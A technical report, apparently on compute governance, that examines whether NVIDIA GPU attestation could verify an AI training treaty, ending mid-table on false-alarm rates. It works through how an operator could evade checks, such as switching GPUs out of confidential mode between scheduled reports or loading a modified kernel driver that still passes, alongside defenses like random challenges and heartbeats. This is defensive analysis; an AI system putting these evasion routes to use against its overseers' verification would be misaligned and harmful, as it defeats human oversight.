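NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists all three successive versions of the claims that the company's verification software and online service include in their results. The newest version has up to 31 claims for each GPU. Most record whether a check succeeded, such as whether a certificate was valid, the nonce matched, or the software could find the reference values. Others give the GPU's model, identifier, and driver and VBIOS versions, and show whether secure boot was on.

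None of the three versions includes uptime, boot count or boot seed. Debug status appears only as "enabled" or "disabled". A verifier therefore has to read "disabled" in its weakest standard sense, under which debugging may have been on earlier in the same boot.

The lists also have no claim that states the GPU's confidential mode, so someone who sees only these results has to infer it from whether the measurements matched the reference values. A treaty verifier would do better to obtain the signed report itself, which records the mode and might also hold details that NVIDIA's software doesn't turn into claims. But apart from the unexplained event log, NVIDIA has documented nothing in the report that covers time before the current boot.

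NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card already reports a little more history than NVIDIA's GPUs do. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card's measurements include two bits for each kind of debug token, a credential that unlocks debugging. One bit shows whether the token is in use now, and the other shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. The second bit gives roughly the same information as "disabled since boot" and has the same limit, since a reset ends the period it covers. Even so, it can reveal debugging that someone turned on and off again an hour before the report, which NVIDIA's two-valued GPU claim can't do.

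The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, has written its own rules for using the standard, the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*. The profile is meant for many kinds of device, including accelerators. It requires four claims: the nonce, the debug status, the measurements and an identifier for the profile. Uptime, boot count and boot seed are optional. The profile describes its optional claims as "typically non-verifiable" and informational.

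A cloud customer has no expected value to compare with an uptime of 600 seconds. A treaty verifier that has kept the previous report does, because it knows that report's date and can work out whether 600 seconds is consistent with the device not having rebooted since then. The uptime is only as reliable as the firmware that produces it, but so are the measurements. A treaty could reasonably make all three claims mandatory, although the current profile requires none of them.

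The profile can also include two hashes of each piece of firmware, a current digest and a "journey" digest. The journey digest belongs to an integrity register, where the device usually combines each new measurement with the existing value. Two devices running identical firmware now could have different journey digests if one of them had loaded something else first. This could expose an operator who swapped firmware and swapped it back, if the register kept its value through the swap. If the register is cleared at every full reset, it covers only changes within the current boot. It also tracks only firmware, so switching to ordinary mode under the same firmware might not change the digest.

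The profile's example could easily lead a reader to overestimate what a report claims about the past. It encodes the debug status as the number 2 and labels it "disabled". In the standard, 2 means "disabled since boot", and plain "disabled" is 1. Verifier software that uses the number would treat debugging as having been off since boot, when the device maker may have meant only that it was off at the time of the report. A treaty would have to specify the numbers as well as the names.

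### Newer chips can attest in ordinary mode

Whether a GPU can sign a report in ordinary mode depends on its generation. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for its older Python software recommends that users who can't retrieve a report check that confidential mode is on. This suggests that an H100 in ordinary mode doesn't return a report, in which case the verifier sees only that no report arrived.

Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can attest in ordinary mode through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA made generally available in 2026 and offers free to owners and cloud tenants of its data-center GPUs. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects measurements while the GPU is running, and the GPU signs them. The agent sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs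 once a day or whenever the customer asks for it.

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a setup guide for the agent, confirms that this form of attestation supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs and applies to systems outside confidential mode. Hopper GPUs can use the rest of the service. On the newer chips, a verifier could therefore in principle receive signed reports in both modes, through the confidential virtual machine in confidential mode and through Fleet Intelligence in ordinary mode. If a treaty required reports in both modes, the operator could no longer explain a missing report by saying the GPU was in ordinary mode.

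However, a pass shows only that a genuine GPU had approved firmware and an approved configuration when it signed the report. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't describe any measurement of the program the GPU is running, so a GPU training a forbidden model on approved firmware should pass. NVIDIA also doesn't say that the report covers the hours since the last check.

The operator also controls the attestation schedule. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page for the agent lists a default interval of 24 hours, a minimum of 5 minutes, and a setting that turns attestation off. The operator changes these settings in a file on its own server. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide adds commands that stop the agent or remove the machine from the service, after which the agent exports nothing until someone enrolls it again. These controls are reasonable in a product for owners who want to find misconfigured chips, but a treaty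 verifier would have to forbid the operator to use them and would have to treat a missed check as a violation.

Fleet Intelligence keeps a history that shows owners how busy their GPUs have been, how much power they used and when they were down. This is close to what a treaty verifier would want to know. But the history comes from the agent on the operator's server, and NVIDIA mentions device signatures only for the attestation measurements. A dishonest operator could try to alter the usage figures before they left the building.

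According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, since version 1.5 a customer can also request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA. An operator could give the PDF to a third party, who could confirm that nobody had edited it since NVIDIA signed it. The signature would not show that the agent had supplied accurate usage figures or that it had been running all month.

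### How much work fits between daily checks

If each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster performs 4×10^18. The per-GPU rate is about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for training a large model. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would perform about 3.1×10^25 operations in that time.

The cluster could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, or about a third of the period.

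Suppose the GPUs are H100s and the verifier requests one report a day from each, always at 9:00. The operator can run undeclared work in ordinary mode, save its progress shortly before 9:00, reset the GPUs into confidential mode, supply the reports and switch back. The two switches take roughly four minutes. Even if the whole process takes an hour, including stopping and restarting the training job, the operator still has 23 hours a day for undeclared work.

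| Undeclared use over 90 days | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 3.1×10^24 | 31% |
| 29 days in all | 1.0×10^25 | 100% |
| All but one hour a day | 3.0×10^25 | 298% |
| All but ten minutes a day | 3.1×10^25 | 309% |

The verifier would have 900,000 valid reports, one for each GPU on each of 90 days, yet nearly all of the 3.1×10^25 operations would run during unattested time.

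Smaller gaps also matter, but less. An operator who could hide only 10% of the cluster's time would need about 290 days to reach the EU threshold, or a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs to reach it in 90 days. A verifier that could limit unattested time to 10% would therefore hinder a single run of this size, but would not rule out smaller models or a run that continued for most of a year.

If the H100s could report their uptime, the verifier would see that every GPU had booted shortly before 9:00 each day. That would look suspicious across 10,000 chips, but the operator could say it hands the cluster to a new customer each morning. The boot count would rise by two a day, which would weaken that excuse but not disprove it, since the operator could claim that the customer changes twice a day.

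On Blackwell GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, the operator wouldn't need the daily hour. The agent takes measurements while the GPU runs in ordinary mode, so the undeclared training job could continue through the check. With approved firmware, the GPUs should pass every day for 90 days, and the operator could use all 3.1×10^25 operations for the undeclared model.

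## Unmeasured work inside confidential mode

Keeping the GPUs in confidential mode would not by itself prevent an undeclared training run. Suppose a treaty required the same 10,000 GPUs to stay in that mode for all 90 days, and the verifier had proof that they did. If training took 13% longer, as in the Blackwell benchmarks, the cluster could still perform about 2.75×10^25 operations, or 275% of the EU threshold, though slower traffic between servers would reduce that figure. The verifier wouldn't know what the GPUs had trained, because their reports don't identify the program, the model or the data.

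### What the 64 records leave out

NVIDIA can publish reference values for the fuses, firmware, microcode and settings that the H100's 64 measurement records cover, but not for customers' programs, which it has never seen.

A CUDA program, code written for NVIDIA's GPUs, reaches the chip after boot. According to Gu and colleagues, the confidential virtual machine sends the encrypted code through the bounce buffer. One of the GPU's copy engines then checks that nobody altered the code and decrypts it into protected memory, where it runs. The check establishes that the code came from the virtual machine, but it doesn't examine what the code does. Model weights and training data go through the same kind of encrypted transfer.

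The documentation for Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, includes a sample result that repeats NVIDIA's standard claims for each of two Blackwell GPUs (Intel, 2026). The result would be the same whether a GPU was processing a hospital's scans or training a forbidden model.

### A modified driver that still passed

The GPU's report doesn't even cover all of NVIDIA's own software. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes modifying, compiling and loading the NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. With the modified module loaded, a Hopper GPU still passed attestation, although NVIDIA's reference values include a set labeled "driver".

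According to the reply, the label refers to firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The driver runs on the CPU, so the user concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover it.

Harmless changes to the GPU itself, by contrast, can make attestation fail. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU by programming fuses. NVIDIA warned that this repair changes the measurements, and that driver versions before r550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate. An honest owner's repaired GPU could therefore fail attestation while a GPU with a tampered kernel driver passed.

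The driver matters to a treaty verifier because it configures the GPU and holds the keys to the encrypted session. It would also be a natural place to add code that records what the GPU runs. If the verifier relied only on the GPU's report, an operator could remove that code and the GPU would still pass attestation.

### What the virtual machine's report adds

The CPU's report can fill part of the gap. On Intel's TDX, the CPU hashes the initial contents of the confidential virtual machine into a register called MRTD, and this hash is the launch measurement. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that on Google's machines these contents are only the firmware. Measurements of the rest of the boot chain, including the kernel, go into four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3.

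Software can add to a runtime register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The CPU combines each new measurement with what the register already holds:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

If the software adds *A* and then *B*, the register's final value depends on both measurements and their order. A verifier with a list of the measurements can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed register value. If an operator later deleted *A* from the list, the two values would not match. Google Cloud lets customers add measurements of their own programs to RTMR3, but RTMR3 will have no record of a program if nobody adds its measurement.

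Attestation evidence generally describes the initial state, according to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, which list TDX's runtime measurement as an exception. AMD's SEV-SNP also has a launch measurement, and a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers, can record measurements of later boot stages. But Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* notes that AMD's hardware attests to the launch measurement, while software attests to the TPM's measurements. A treaty verifier would have to make sure the operator couldn't tamper with that software.

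Several companies now combine the CPU's and GPU's evidence. Intel describes the GPU alone as an incomplete protected environment because the virtual machine controls what the GPU receives. Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU's evidence itself, has NVIDIA check the GPU's evidence, and returns one signed result. A request can include up to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 would need at least 1,250 requests to check every GPU once.

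In May 2026, staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposed a common format for such results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes the launch measurement, all four runtime registers, and the debug and secure-boot settings. An optional field indicates whether the CPU, virtual machine and GPU are provably bound to each other, which would help a verifier reject a report from a small virtual machine unconnected to the GPU in question.

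The draft does less to identify the work. One field can hold an identifier for the workload, but the virtual machine's owner chooses the value, so an operator could give two models the same one. Kostal and colleagues also leave "workload-specific data-flow constraints" out of scope and assume in their trust model that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which large training jobs commonly use. These choices suit a customer deciding whether to release a key, but a treaty would need a different profile.

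### A known image can run an unknown program

Suppose the operator starts a confidential virtual machine from a standard Linux image with NVIDIA's driver, the Python language and a common AI library. Every measurement matches the verifier's reference values. An engineer then logs in, downloads a training script and runs it. The launch measurement doesn't change, because it describes the image as it was at launch. The runtime registers change only if some software adds the script to them.

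Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* calls the lack of measurements after launch a "notable gap" and proposes to fill it with IMA, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture. IMA hashes files as the system loads them and keeps a list of the hashes. Narayanan and colleagues (2023) describe runtime attestation that combines this list with the boot measurements and compares both with a policy of acceptable values. Their definition includes kernel extensions loaded after boot, so such a policy could have exposed the forum user's modified module.

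IMA works best when each program is a file with a known hash, which is often not the case in AI work. The same Python interpreter can run a permitted training script or a forbidden one, and it can receive code over the network that is never saved as a file. AI libraries also compile some GPU code while they run. Different weights or training data can turn a permitted job into a forbidden one even when the program is unchanged.

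| Component | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|
| GPU fuses, firmware and settings | GPU report |
| Virtual machine's firmware and kernel | CPU report, if its measurements cover the whole boot chain |
| NVIDIA kernel driver | CPU report, if its measurements extend to the driver, or IMA |
| Program files started after boot | IMA, if the policy includes them |
| Code received over the network or compiled while running | None, unless other software records it |
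| Model weights and training data | None, unless other software records them |

### What a restricted image would have to enforce

The verifier could instead require an image that can do only a few things. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes such an image for companies that want to serve a model on somebody else's hardware. The image contains an inference server, which runs a finished model for users, and the few components the server needs. Nobody can log in interactively or through SSH, the usual tool for remote access. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also rules out a root shell and limits outgoing connections to a few services, such as the one that releases keys.

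A change to the kernel, driver or inference server changes the measurements, and the key service then withholds the model's key until someone approves the new values. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider supplies the image and the platform operator launches it. An operator under a treaty would do both and would already have the key to its own model, so withholding the key wouldn't stop it from running an unapproved image. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider, here also the operator, responsible for securing the image. The verifier would need to inspect the image and how it was built, or have it built by a body both sides trust.

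A treaty image would need to keep the operator from running other software on the GPU. It would have to enforce at least these rules:

- The operator can't open a shell, attach a debugger or start a program outside the approved set.
- The kernel checks system files against known hashes as it reads them. Linux's dm-verity feature can do this for a read-only disk.
- Approved programs don't accept new code disguised as data or settings.
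- Work reaches the GPU only through the approved server.
- The server hashes each model before loading it and includes the hash in signed evidence.

The server must hash the model because the image's measurements can be the same whichever model it loads. NVIDIA's design, for example, lets the server fetch encrypted weights after boot. Parts of the enforcement already exist for containers, packaged programs that run inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA describes an agent in the virtual machine that applies a fixed policy and blocks unauthorized commands from the host. A treaty version would also have to block commands from the virtual machine's owner.

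Restricted images suit inference better than training. A company can serve millions of users with one version of its server software, but researchers change training code often. If each change needed a new image and the verifier's approval, they would spend much of their time waiting. For training, it may be more practical to allow new code and record exactly what ran.

### Time of check to time of use

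Security researchers call the general problem time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A system passes a check in one state and is in another when it does the work. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that a utility attests once per billing period. An attacker could change a meter's software, falsify its readings for weeks and restore the original software just before the check. Unpredictable checks wouldn't necessarily help, since malware that detects the request can erase itself before the measurement begins.

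In their definition, the verifier chooses a time *t*₀. An attestation method is secure against the problem if a device can't pass once its program memory has differed from the expected contents at any moment since *t*₀. Ordinary attestation doesn't satisfy this definition because it checks the memory only at the time of the attestation.

Their solution, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects every write to program memory and stores the time of the latest one in a protected location. Software can read that location, but an attempt to change it resets the device. At the next check, the device computes a keyed hash of the program memory, the stored time and the verifier's nonce. If the verifier confirms that the hash matches the expected software and that the stored time is earlier than *t*₀, the software hasn't changed since *t*₀. Malware can't hide by restoring the original program, because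 doing so also updates the stored time.

Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version stores a nonce instead. After any change to the program, the verifier's next authenticated request puts its nonce in the protected location. If later reports contain the same nonce, the program has not changed since that request. The device must authenticate requests, or an attacker could submit an old nonce after changing the program.

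De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built both versions on an open-source design of the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller. The version with a clock used 1.4% more logic and 1.4% more registers than the unmodified design, and the clockless version used 3.8% more logic and 4.8% more registers. Neither slowed attestation. The alternative, measuring often enough to catch fast malware, left ordinary programs less than 22% of the processor's time in their example.

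RATA's overhead is low partly because these devices are simple. They run at 1 to 16 megahertz, have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, and execute code from a program area that seldom changes. The H100 tested by Gu and colleagues has 80 gigabytes of memory and receives new code and data throughout a job, so a record of the latest change to that memory would almost always show a very recent one. RATA also ignores changes to data memory, where a GPU would hold its model. It treats every reset as a change, so it couldn't distinguish a reset into ordinary mode from a reset between customers.

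Another approach records that a particular program ran. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) presents a design, later called APEX, in which hardware controls a one-bit flag that software can't change. The device runs the chosen code, stores the output, and attests to the code, output and flag together. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the flag can be 1 only if the code ran properly and no other software interfered with its data during the run. An attested flag of 1 therefore proves to the verifier that the expected code produced the output.

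On a GPU, a comparable proof could tie a declared training program to the weights it produced. But the 2019 design requires the code to run without interruption, which is unrealistic for a training job that takes weeks, though reasonable for reading a sensor. Proving that one program ran also doesn't prove that no others did, so the verifier would still need compute accounting.

### Software that records each workload

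The nearest equivalent on today's GPUs would be measured software that runs in the confidential virtual machine and records every workload before the GPU runs it. The software would hash the program, the starting weights and the data, then either add the hashes to a runtime register or put one hash of its whole record in the 64 bytes of custom data that a TDX report can hold. The CPU would sign the result together with the software's measurements. A verifier could then check that the approved software had started and that the operator hadn't altered its record.

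The recorder would have to capture everything the GPU runs, which is harder than adding a few lines to the kernel driver. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver supplies encryption keys to CUDA's user-mode software, which can then use its own secure channels to the GPU. A recorder that logged only the key requests would show that a program had gained access, but not necessarily what code it later sent. The recorder could allow only programs that it had already hashed and that couldn't load new code. Otherwise it would need to work inside the user-mode software, which is closed source, so the verifier would need NVIDIA's help to inspect that software.

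Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem for on-chip verification. Even if trustworthy system software can see the GPU's code and memory, a verifier still needs a way to check what the code does and to find the model and data, which the operator may have disguised. For example, an operator could hide a second model's weights in a file declared as training data, and the recorder would still hash the file correctly. The verifier therefore also needs a confidential way to examine the program and files behind each hash.

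## Continuous attestation by heartbeat and random challenge

An operator could hide a 90-day training run behind 900,000 valid reports because it knew the verifier would ask at 9:00 and had an hour to prepare. A verifier can remove that preparation time in two ways. With a heartbeat, the chip signs its state at fixed intervals so short that the operator can't do useful work between them. With a random challenge, the verifier sends a nonce at an unpredictable time and sets a deadline for the answer. Baker and colleagues list randomly timed queries with fast answers among several ways to show that the required firmware is continuously present on a chip.

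Both designs concern the chip's mode and firmware but don't identify the program that a GPU runs in confidential mode, so the verifier would still need software that records each workload.

### One round of challenge and answer

Suppose the verifier wants to challenge one GPU in a cluster of 10,000. The verifier's computer uses secret random numbers to choose the GPU and the time of the challenge. It then generates a nonce, sends it and starts a timer. Software in the confidential virtual machine returns signed reports from the GPU and the CPU.

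The verifier checks the nonce, mode and measurements as usual, and also that the answer arrived before the deadline and came from the GPU it chose.

A challenge can bypass the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how the management controller on BlueField, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, can request signed measurements. The controller accepts a nonce, starts the measurement as a background task, and writes an entry in the machine's event log. The operator could watch that log for challenges, but a short enough deadline would leave no time to react.

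A signed report showing ordinary mode would be direct evidence of the GPU's mode at that moment. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because the GPU may be in ordinary mode, broken, or cut off by a network fault. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. An agreement on AI chips would also need to allow for some unanswered challenges, since honest operators' GPUs fail too.

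### The chance of catching an absence

If a GPU spends a fraction *f* of its time out of confidential mode and can't return before the deadline, a challenge at a random moment catches it with probability *f*. The chance that *k* independent challenges all miss is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so:

probability of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If a GPU spends 10% of its time out of confidential mode, ten random challenges have a 65% chance of catching it, and 29 have a 95% chance. If it spends 1% of its time out of that mode, the verifier needs 299 challenges for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* challenges, where *f* is the fraction of time the GPU is out of confidential mode.

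The formula fails if the operator can predict when the next challenge will come. If a verifier promised exactly 29 challenges in 90 days, the operator could count them and safely switch the chip out of confidential mode after the last. One challenge a day at a random hour has a similar flaw, because once it arrives, the operator knows there won't be another before midnight.

The verifier can avoid this by giving every minute the same small chance of a challenge, whatever has happened before. If challenges arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, absences totaling *T* hours go undetected with probability e^(−λ*T*), so a 95% chance of detection requires λ*T* to be about 3. For a GPU that is away for 10% of 90 days, *T* is 216 hours, so one challenge every 72 hours on average is enough.

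### The deadline must be shorter than the way back

If a challenge arrives while a GPU is in ordinary mode, the operator has to reset it, boot it into confidential mode and obtain a report. If the deadline allows time for all three steps, the operator can compute in ordinary mode between challenges and switch in time to answer each one, so the verifier could send any number of challenges without detecting the ordinary-mode work.

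Suppose a GPU is absent for *L* seconds, counted until it can answer again, and the deadline for answering a challenge is a shorter *d* seconds. The GPU can answer in time only if the challenge arrives in the last *d* seconds of the absence, so a challenge at a random time during the absence catches it with probability (*L* − *d*)/*L*. For an absence of an hour and a deadline of 30 seconds, that is 99%.

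The deadline should not be based on NVIDIA's figure of one to two minutes for a mode change, because that figure describes an administrator using standard cluster software with no reason to hurry. A cheating operator could store the confidential setting in advance, as soon as the GPU had started in ordinary mode. When a challenge arrived, the operator would only have to trigger the reset and wait for the GPU to become ready. A verifier would have to get engineers to make this sequence as fast as they can on every GPU model, then set the deadline below their best time.

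GPUs that stay in confidential mode also have to meet the deadline. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports that Keylime, an open-source system that attests servers through their TPM security chips, needs about 12 seconds for a server's first attestation and under 3 seconds for each later one. These times are for servers, but a GPU's deadline would rely on a similar difference between a machine that is ready and one that is starting up. If a GPU in confidential mode could answer in 3 seconds and one outside it needed at least 30 seconds to return, a 10-second deadline would separate the two.

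### Sampling a whole cluster

The verifier can avoid sending 29 challenges to each GPU by choosing both the GPU and the time of each challenge at random. The chance that a challenge catches a GPU out of confidential mode then equals the share of the cluster's GPU-hours spent out of that mode. That share is 10% whether all 10,000 GPUs leave the mode for 9 of the 90 days or 1,000 of them leave it for the whole period.

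The table uses the same cluster as before, with 4×10^14 useful operations per second on each GPU.

| Use outside confidential mode over 90 days | Share of GPU-hours | Operations | Challenges for a 95% chance | Challenges for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs for 29 days | 32% | 1.0×10^25 | 8 | 12 |
| All GPUs for 9 days | 10% | 3.1×10^24 | 29 | 44 |
| 100 GPUs throughout | 1% | 3.1×10^23 | 299 | 459 |
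| One server with 8 GPUs throughout | 0.08% | 2.5×10^22 | 3,744 | 5,755 |

Eight unpredictable challenges to the whole cluster would give the verifier a 95% chance of catching a run that reached the EU threshold in ordinary mode. The verifier would want to send more, to find the run before it finished. At ten challenges a day, an operator that took every GPU out of confidential mode could expect the first challenge within about two and a half hours. Finding one diverted server would take 3,744 challenges, which is still only 42 a day.

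A challenge may also reach a GPU while it is out of confidential mode and still fail to expose it, for example if the verifier accepts a false excuse. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) describes a scheme that challenges one of a vehicle's controllers in each round, and it accounts for the chance that corrupted firmware passes undetected. The GPU calculation needs the same correction. If the verifier wrongly excused half of the missed answers, each challenge would be half as likely to succeed, and catching a GPU that is out of confidential mode 10% of the time would take 59 challenges instead of 29.

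### Heartbeats that reveal an absence

A heartbeat always reveals when a GPU leaves confidential mode, provided that leaving and returning takes longer than the interval between beats. If the round trip takes four minutes and the GPU has to sign every minute, it will miss several beats. The operator can know the schedule, because the gaps between beats are too short to leave and return.

*DARPA* (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks), by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), develops this approach for networks of small devices such as factory sensors. They observed that an attacker who wants to open a device and extract its keys usually has to disconnect it for hours or even weeks. So in their protocol, each device broadcasts a signed, timestamped heartbeat at regular intervals. The other devices forward it and log which devices were present, and the network's owner later collects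 the logs.

A device can be absent without detection for at most

*t*_hb + 2δ + *t*_tx

where *t*_hb is the interval between heartbeats, δ is the largest difference between any two devices' clocks, and *t*_tx is the longest delay in delivering a message. With a heartbeat every 60 seconds, clocks that agree to within a second and a delay of one second, the limit is 63 seconds. The protocol works if this limit is shorter than the time an attacker needs. In a simulation of 1,000 devices on links of only 20 kilobits per second, one round took about 13 seconds.

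An attacker on a GPU cluster would need time to leave confidential mode, do some useful work and return. A one-minute heartbeat would probably be short enough to detect this. It would also support the assumption that the GPUs' keys are still secret, since an operator who removed a GPU to extract its key would miss hours of heartbeats. However, Ibrahim and colleagues exclude from their analysis attacks that read a key from a running device's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

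Their protocol requires at least one device that the attacker has not captured, and they consider it impossible to stop an attacker who captures every device. A treaty operator has every GPU in its own building. If all the GPUs left confidential mode together, none would remain to log the others' absence. The verifier could permanently install its own sealed device on the cluster's network to log absences, or have the heartbeats sent outside the building.

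Clocks are another weak point. Ibrahim and colleagues found that malware on the devices could turn their clocks back to make a late heartbeat look on time. They concluded that each device needs a clock that software can't change, or a small protected memory that holds the time of the last heartbeat. A GPU would need neither if the verifier sent a new nonce for every heartbeat, but the verifier would then need a permanent connection to the cluster.

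### Clusters with no outside connection

Some operators won't allow a permanent connection. An air gap, which physically separates a network from all others, is a strong defense against the theft of model weights, and military users may insist on one. Baker and colleagues warn in a footnote that low-latency queries may be incompatible with an air gap, because a challenge and its answer can't cross the gap within seconds.

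GPUs behind an air gap could instead take measurements on their own schedule and store them until an inspector arrives. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, built such a system for small unattended devices. At each scheduled time *t*, the device hashes its memory and stores a record:

*M*_t = ( *t*, H(mem_t), MAC_K(*t*, H(mem_t)) )

H(mem_t) is the hash of the memory, and MAC_K is a keyed checksum that only a holder of the secret key *K* can compute. The records don't need protected storage because malware can delete or change them but can't forge replacements, so the verifier detects any tampering when it collects them.

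Collection is also fast. On a 1-gigahertz test board, handing over a stored record took 0.015 milliseconds, while hashing 10 megabytes of memory and computing the checksum took 285.6 milliseconds. With on-demand attestation, the verifier has to wait while the device does the hashing and computes the checksum.

The design separates the interval between measurements, which determines how long malware can be present without leaving a trace, from the interval between collections, which determines how late the verifier finds out. If inspectors visited the 10,000-GPU cluster every 90 days, an undeclared run that started just after one visit would reach the EU threshold 61 days before the next. They would have to visit at least every four weeks to discover the run before it reached the threshold.

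A fixed schedule has the same weakness as the 9:00 reports, so Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals. The device calculates the time of the next measurement from its secret key and hides the timer from all other software. A GPU could do the same with a key in its fuses, as long as the operator who owns the GPU can't read the key. NVIDIA's GPUs currently sign only on request, so NVIDIA would have to write firmware that kept the schedule through resets and in every mode. If an operator then ran a GPU in ordinary mode for a week, the records for that week would either show that mode or be missing.

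In *SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017), the device also starts each attestation itself, to protect it from attackers who flood it with fake attestation requests. A cluster that accepted no requests would have the same protection, so self-triggered attestation might appeal to operators who worry about letting a foreign verifier's traffic into their network.

Keylime's push mode offers a partial answer, since the verifier never connects to the machine. Documentation distributed by AlmaLinux, a version of Linux, recommends this mode for air-gapped networks that don't permit inbound connections. In each round, the machine contacts the verifier, receives a nonce, sends its evidence and waits for a set interval before starting again, according to the documentation. The machine still needs an outbound connection, so this would not work across a complete air gap. The machine also controls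 when each round begins, so push mode provides a heartbeat but doesn't let the verifier issue challenges at unpredictable times.

The verifier could still use random challenges in an air-gapped cluster by putting a small sealed computer inside it. The computer would challenge the GPUs over the local network at times it picked at random, and store the results for the next inspection. The operator would want proof that the computer couldn't leak data, and the verifier would want proof that nobody had opened it.

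### The load of constant checking

Keylime continuously attests servers in ordinary data centers. At a set interval, its verifier requests a quote from each server, which is a signed statement of the values in the TPM, along with IMA's list of file hashes. In tests described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in under a second once it had the evidence. After about three seconds, it had revoked the offending server's network key and the other servers had cut that server off.

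Cutting off a server deters an intruder, but an operator bound by a treaty owns all the servers and could reconnect them. So the verifier would have to rely on the treaty's penalties or on GPUs that limit themselves when they miss a check.

Keylime's retry settings would also need to change. Administrators can set a timeout, a number of retries and waits that grow after each failure (Keylime, 2025). Retries spare cloud companies many pointless alarms, but each one extends the deadline. If the waits doubled from 2 seconds, five retries would add 62 seconds, which might be enough time for a GPU to return to confidential mode.

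The volume of reports is manageable even for heartbeats. If each of 10,000 GPUs reports once a minute, the verifier receives 167 reports a second. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to find faults in its training jobs. It fetches data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and finishes each analysis in under 5 seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs or more. That is at least 1,600 records a second, and collecting them doesn't slow training. Unlike Meta's tool, a heartbeat verifier would also have to check signatures, but it would still need only a modest number of servers. A verifier that sent 42 random challenges a day would use very little of one server's capacity.

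### False alarms from honest outages

Large training runs are interrupted every day. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean about 2.9 a day on a 10,000-GPU cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days Meta spent training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, equivalent to 4.7 a day on 10,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 8 a day on 10,000. Over 90 days, the verifier should therefore expect roughly 260 to 720 interruptions at an honest operator's 10,000-GPU cluster.

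Most training failures would leave nearly every GPU able to answer a challenge. Training usually keeps all GPUs in step, so one fault stops the whole job, but the healthy GPUs only sit idle. Often even the affected GPU could still sign a report. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, classified three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Overloaded CPUs caused 11% of the incidents and full disks 5%, while unavailable GPUs, GPU memory errors and operating-system crashes together caused less than 1%. The largest group, at 36%, was CUDA errors, which can come from software or hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a separate ByteDance figure for 19 large jobs, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could fix 73%.

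Some failed servers stay offline long after the work they interrupted has resumed. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and many of the repairs required the vendor. If 5% of servers failed each month and each was offline for a week, about 1.2% of GPU-hours would be lost.

Deliberate restarts add a little more time when GPUs can't respond. Wan and colleagues describe a 1,000-GPU job that ran in 28 stretches over ten days, partly because engineers kept improving the code. If each restart included a reset that made the GPUs unresponsive for two minutes, the resets would take up 0.4% of the ten days.

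The number of false alarms depends heavily on the design. The next table assumes that each of the 2.9 daily interruptions takes one eight-GPU server offline for a full day, which removes 0.23% of the cluster's GPU-hours.

| Design, over 90 days | Reports expected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every minute from each GPU | 1.3 billion | About 260, one for each server outage |
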